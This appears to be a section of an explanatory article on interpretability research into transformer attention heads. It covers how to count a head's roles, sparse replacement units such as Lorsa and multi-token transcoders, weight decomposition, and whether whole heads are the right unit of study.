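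Predicting what a head does also involves how it chooses what to copy. "Attend to the token after an earlier word with the same meaning" covers both repeated English words and translations, so matching within and across languages would be one role. Real heads have exceptions to such rules, however. The line-width head joins the two tokens of a year only up to 1986, so a rule covering all years from 1000 to 1999 fails for the last 13, but few people would count those years as a separate role.

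A rule can also predict everything a head does by joining unrelated behaviours with "or". The criterion therefore has to require a rule shorter than a list of those behaviours, and a rule's length depends on which concepts we allow it to use. The criterion can't yet be applied to answer selection, because nobody has a precise rule to test.

Counting roles as distinct when they can be removed separately seems more objective, and the test that Luger and colleagues propose for the line-width head relies on this criterion. But it could split induction into a huge number of roles. A researcher might be able to remove matches between English and French while leaving those between English and German. The method of He and colleagues already finds separate units for induction on last names, on abbreviations and in Italian. Luger and colleagues object that methods like this one, which give each unit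 a single output direction, split copying and succession into many pieces that might be easier to understand as single behaviours.

The result also depends on where one removes the features. For the answer-selection head, multiple-choice questions and sentiment involve different features in the residual stream, so removing the features for one behaviour there would probably leave the other intact. But the head's key weights map several of these features to similar directions, so removing one of those directions inside the head would probably damage both behaviours. The same head would therefore have two roles when tested in the residual stream, but only one when tested inside the head.

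Superposition causes the opposite error. In the toy head with three jobs, removing the diagonal direction from the values would eliminate the question job but also halve the price signal. This criterion would therefore count two unrelated jobs as one role because they share a direction.

Prediction and removal work better together. One could count two roles if the rule for one behaviour doesn't help predict the other, then use removal to check that the head's weights support the distinction. Induction across languages would then count as one role even if someone could remove one language at a time. For the line-width head, measuring lines and joining the parts of a year would provisionally count as two roles until someone tests whether they can be separated. If removal damaged both, superposition might be the reason, so that result alone wouldn't show that they were one role. The number of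 roles in the answer-selection head would remain open until someone writes a rule precise enough to test.

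## Units other than the whole head

Researchers can assign roles to units other than the head, instead of counting the roles each head has. They already do this for MLPs with transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate an MLP using many small units, only a few of which are active at a time. These units are often easier to interpret than neurons. An equivalent for attention is harder to build because each unit has to select earlier positions as well as determine what information to carry from them.

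### Thousands of small units

He and colleagues call their replacement for an attention layer Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa. It takes in the same residual stream vectors $x_j$ as the original layer. Each unit $u$ has an attention pattern $A^u$, like a head, but reads along only one direction, $w_v^u$, and writes along only one direction, $w_o^u$:

$$z_i^u = \sum_{j\le i} A^u_{ij}\,(w_v^u\cdot x_j), \qquad \hat h_i = \sum_{u\,\in\,\mathrm{top}_K} z_i^u\, w_o^u .$$

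Only the $K$ units with the largest activations $z$ contribute at each position. Training adjusts the directions and the query and key weights to bring $\hat h_i$ as close as possible to the combined output of the original heads.

The unit that performs induction on "you", for example, compares the current word with the word before an earlier "you", such as "thank". If it gives 0.8 of its attention to that "you", whose component along $w_v$ is 5, and the rest to tokens whose component is 0, its activation is 0.8 × 5 = 4. It therefore adds four times its output direction, which raises the logit of "you".

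At each position, 64 of the roughly 6,000 units are active in Pythia-160M, and 128 of about 32,000 in a version for Llama-3.1 8B. The replacement left 11.2% to 12.4% of the variance in the layer's output unexplained, depending on how the researchers set the query and key weights. The result was worst when they copied these weights from the original heads and froze them, so the units seem to need somewhat different attention patterns from the heads they replace.

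He and colleagues also had GPT-4o describe Lorsa units and sparse autoencoder features from the texts where each was most active, then predict their activity on other texts. Lorsa units scored significantly higher in 6 of 24 comparisons and lower in 3, with no clear difference in the other 15, so they are about as easy to describe as the features.

Some of these units have much narrower roles than any usual head label describes. When Llama processes "36+62=", three units bring information about the first number to the end of the prompt. One is active for numbers from 27 to 43, one for numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one for numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three, and three other units identify 62 in a similar way. In the 2026 conference version of the paper, He and colleagues also report "subtoken induction heads", which match characters instead of whole tokens.

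Most of the original Lorsa units were never active, which wasted most of the computation. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, linked this to attention outputs, which effectively occupy about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs. When they initialized the units within the occupied subspace, far fewer stayed inactive and reconstruction improved. Their procedure also initializes each group of units from the weights of one original head, which could partly explain any close correspondence between trained units and heads.

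### A wide layer with a penalty on complexity

Lorsa fixes the number of output directions per unit at one. In 2025, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, described an attempt at Anthropic to let training determine it. They stress that this work was preliminary. They gave a layer with many more heads the same input as the original layer and trained it to reproduce the original's output. A penalty on each head kept its two circuits simple:

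$$\big[\,\lVert W_Q^{\top} W_K\rVert_*\;\lVert W_O W_V\rVert_*\,\big]^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac12<\beta<1 .$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. The penalty should separate unrelated jobs but keep a single complex job together. Suppose that every singular value is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.75:

| What the layer has to do | Penalty with one head | Penalty with separate one-direction heads |
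|---|---|---|
| Complete two unrelated phrases | $(2\times2)^{0.75} = 2.83$ | $1 + 1 = 2$ |
| Copy, using 3 directions for matching and 4 for content | $(3\times4)^{0.75} = 6.45$ | $12$ |

Splitting is more efficient for the phrases but not for copying, where any match can lead to any content, so one-direction heads would have to cover all 12 combinations. Putting both phrases in one head would be more efficient if $\beta$ were below 0.5, and splitting the copying would be more efficient if $\beta$ were above 1.

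The trained layer contained some heads that completed specific phrases and others that seemed to perform induction, as the researchers had hoped. But the results were always somewhat messy. Jermyn and colleagues think this was most likely because they hadn't optimised the training well. Scaling to many heads was difficult, and they had no clear measure for comparing the many possible settings and loss functions. They give no reconstruction figures for this layer. They think the approach could probably work, but not easily.

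### Multi-token transcoders

Jermyn and colleagues then simplified the problem by keeping the model's own attention patterns. A multi-token transcoder takes in the residual stream over a whole text. An encoder calculates how active each feature $k$ is at each position $j$, written $a_{jk}$. The feature moves to later positions through a learned mixture of the original heads' patterns $A^h$, and a decoder writes it along a direction $d_k$:

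$$\hat h_i = \sum_k d_k \sum_{j\le i}\Big(\sum_h \lambda_{kh}\, A^h_{ij}\Big)\, a_{jk} .$$

Training sets the encoder, the directions and the mixing weights $\lambda_{kh}$. If a feature has a mixing weight of 0.5 on each of two heads, and those heads attend to a token with weights of 0.9 and 0.5, the feature moves from that token with a strength of 0.7. The output can approximate either the attention layer alone or the attention layer and the MLP together.

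Researchers trained 100,000 features on one layer of an 18-layer model. Many of the features have clear attention patterns. One feature attends to whatever breaks a pattern, such as an occasional 2 in a list of 1s. Another tracks sentiment, and its output changes sign once the text negates a negative statement.

To test whether heads share functions, Jermyn and colleagues also trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. This version usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same reconstruction error, and its features attended more often between apparently unrelated tokens. They took these results as moderate evidence of attention superposition. But mixing patterns from several heads gives every feature more freedom to fit the data, so part of the gap could appear even if each function belonged to one head. The comparison also doesn't identify a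 specific behaviour that several heads share.

The right unit may span more than one layer. Jermyn and colleagues trained a single sparse autoencoder on the values of two layers that contained clear induction heads. At the same error, this autoencoder needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders. Neither a head nor a Lorsa unit can represent a function that spans layers.

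### Copying in many pieces

Lorsa, multi-token transcoders and sparse autoencoders trained on attention outputs all write along one direction per unit. This suits a fixed phrase but not copying or succession. A circuit's rank is the number of independent directions it uses, and the sum of $n$ one-direction units has rank at most $n$. Representing a copying head that uses all 64 of its dimensions therefore takes at least 64 units.

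The pressure to keep few units active probably raises the number further. Copying a word could require many of 64 general-purpose units at once, but it would require only one if each common word had its own unit. This would explain why Lorsa learned a unit for "you".

In the multi-token transcoder, the pieces of one behaviour often have almost the same mixing weights, so researchers can regroup them. Jermyn and colleagues found a smooth range of group sizes, with no natural place to set the number of directions. If attention had two standard kinds of job, one would instead expect many small groups for fixed phrases and a few large ones for copying. Luger and colleagues suggest that most jobs might fit in two to six directions, which people have interpreted before, but that some might need nearly as many as a head has.

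It's also hard to tell why these units attend where they do. Lorsa keeps all 64 query and key dimensions of the Pythia heads, and 64 units share each set of query and key weights. He et al. found that performance fell sharply if they used fewer dimensions than an original head has, or fewer sets than there were original heads. They acknowledge that a group of units with shared weights is almost identical to an ordinary head, except that only some of its output directions are active at a time. A multi-token transcoder doesn't explain attention, because it takes its attention patterns from the model. In a multiple-choice question, this leaves out the most interesting step, choosing which answer to attend to.

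Jermyn and colleagues tried to explain the patterns separately. They learned pairs of features, one for queries and one for keys, and summed the pairs' contributions to the attention score. When each pair had a single query direction and a single key direction, they struggled to match the real patterns with a reasonable number of active pairs. However many pairs they trained, about a thousand made nearly all of the contribution, and these all performed some form of induction, for example on surnames.

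There has been some progress on individual texts. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets users examine Qwen3-1.7B with Lorsa units in place of its attention layers. For each unit, it lists the pairs of query and key features that contributed most to the attention between two positions. These pairs help explain a unit's attention in a particular text but don't provide a general rule for the unit.

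### Dividing the weights

Bushnaq and colleagues make the query and key side easier to interpret by decomposing the weights of their four-layer model instead of imitating its outputs. They write each weight matrix as a sum of pieces that each read from one direction and write to one direction. A second network estimates which pieces matter at each position. During training, they scale down the other pieces by random amounts, or by the amounts that do the most damage, and require the predictions to stay nearly the same.

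The method discourages needlessly splitting one piece into many narrow versions, because several of them would often be switched on together and distort the output. When the researchers allowed between half and four times the usual number of pieces, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In transcoders for the same model's MLPs, the number of units in use grew almost in proportion to the number available.

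The attention score is a sum over pairs of query and key pieces. Layer 1 uses only 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces, so there are at most 720 pairs. One query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It combines with a key piece for "it" and another that responds mainly to "there", so the layer can detect phrases like "it is" and "there is". Most of this happens in L1H3, with a smaller contribution from L1H5. The detector is crude, since a verb can attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

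With all its pieces active, the decomposed model had a loss of 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. With only the pieces that mattered at each position, the loss was between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original model had reached after about 8–12% of its training compute. Using only those pieces therefore loses much of what the model learned. The value and output matrices are still divided into one-direction pieces, so a job like copying would remain split among them unless someone grouped them.

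### Splitting one head

Luger and colleagues proposed a smaller test, which would split the line-width head into three heads that together reproduce it. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published such a split.

Dividing up the existing weights may not work. Suppose we split the toy head with price and bracket jobs into one head for each. At "50", the bracket head finds no match, so it spreads its attention evenly over six positions and gives "(" 17%. It then writes a false bracket signal of 0.17, compared with 0.02 in the original head. To avoid this, the new head needs a harmless position to attend to when nothing matches, such as a start token with a value of zero. Splitting the head would also remove any competition for attention between the original jobs.

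Reproducing the original head's output isn't enough to show that a split is good. Two heads that each had the original attention pattern and half of the OV circuit would together reproduce the output perfectly without separating the head's jobs. Researchers would also have to show, for example, that removing the new head that handles years stops the attention between the parts of a year and leaves the other behaviours intact.

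A successful split would provide a known answer for testing automatic methods. Luger and colleagues expect a good method to find three units in the line-width head but only one, with many dimensions, in the answer-selection head. They suggest trying Lorsa and the other existing methods on a few early heads that are already understood.

### The case for whole heads

The architecture defines a head, so researchers can find one without training anything. L10H7 is the same object for everyone who studies GPT-2 small, whereas Lorsa units depend on how many units someone trains and how many can be active. Training them also takes a lot of compute. A Lorsa layer for Llama-3.1 8B has 512 million parameters, compared with 64 million in the attention layer it replaces. Over the model's 32 layers, that is about 16 billion parameters, twice as many as the whole model has.

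Researchers can also ablate a head exactly, because the layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs plus a constant bias. When they ablate a Lorsa unit, however, they can't tell whether the unexplained 11% of the variance reflects more of the same function. This remainder doesn't seem to be random noise. He et al. found that Lorsa and sparse autoencoders tend to make similar errors on the same tokens, so both may miss the same structure.

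Some heads mostly do one job, such as copy suppression in L10H7. Breaking such a head into hundreds of units could make it harder to understand, though smaller units would probably help with the line-width head. Luger and colleagues therefore study heads as a stand-in until researchers know what better units look like.

Head boundaries could still be useful within a learned decomposition. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) learns features for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and lets each feature read from only one head. The paper argues that a feature with access to every head could merge a shape that one head detects with a word that another detects, giving the feature two unrelated meanings. This argument depends on different heads handling different functions. When Jermyn and colleagues restricted features to single heads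 in a language model, the features became harder to interpret, so the assumption may hold for some models or layers but not others.
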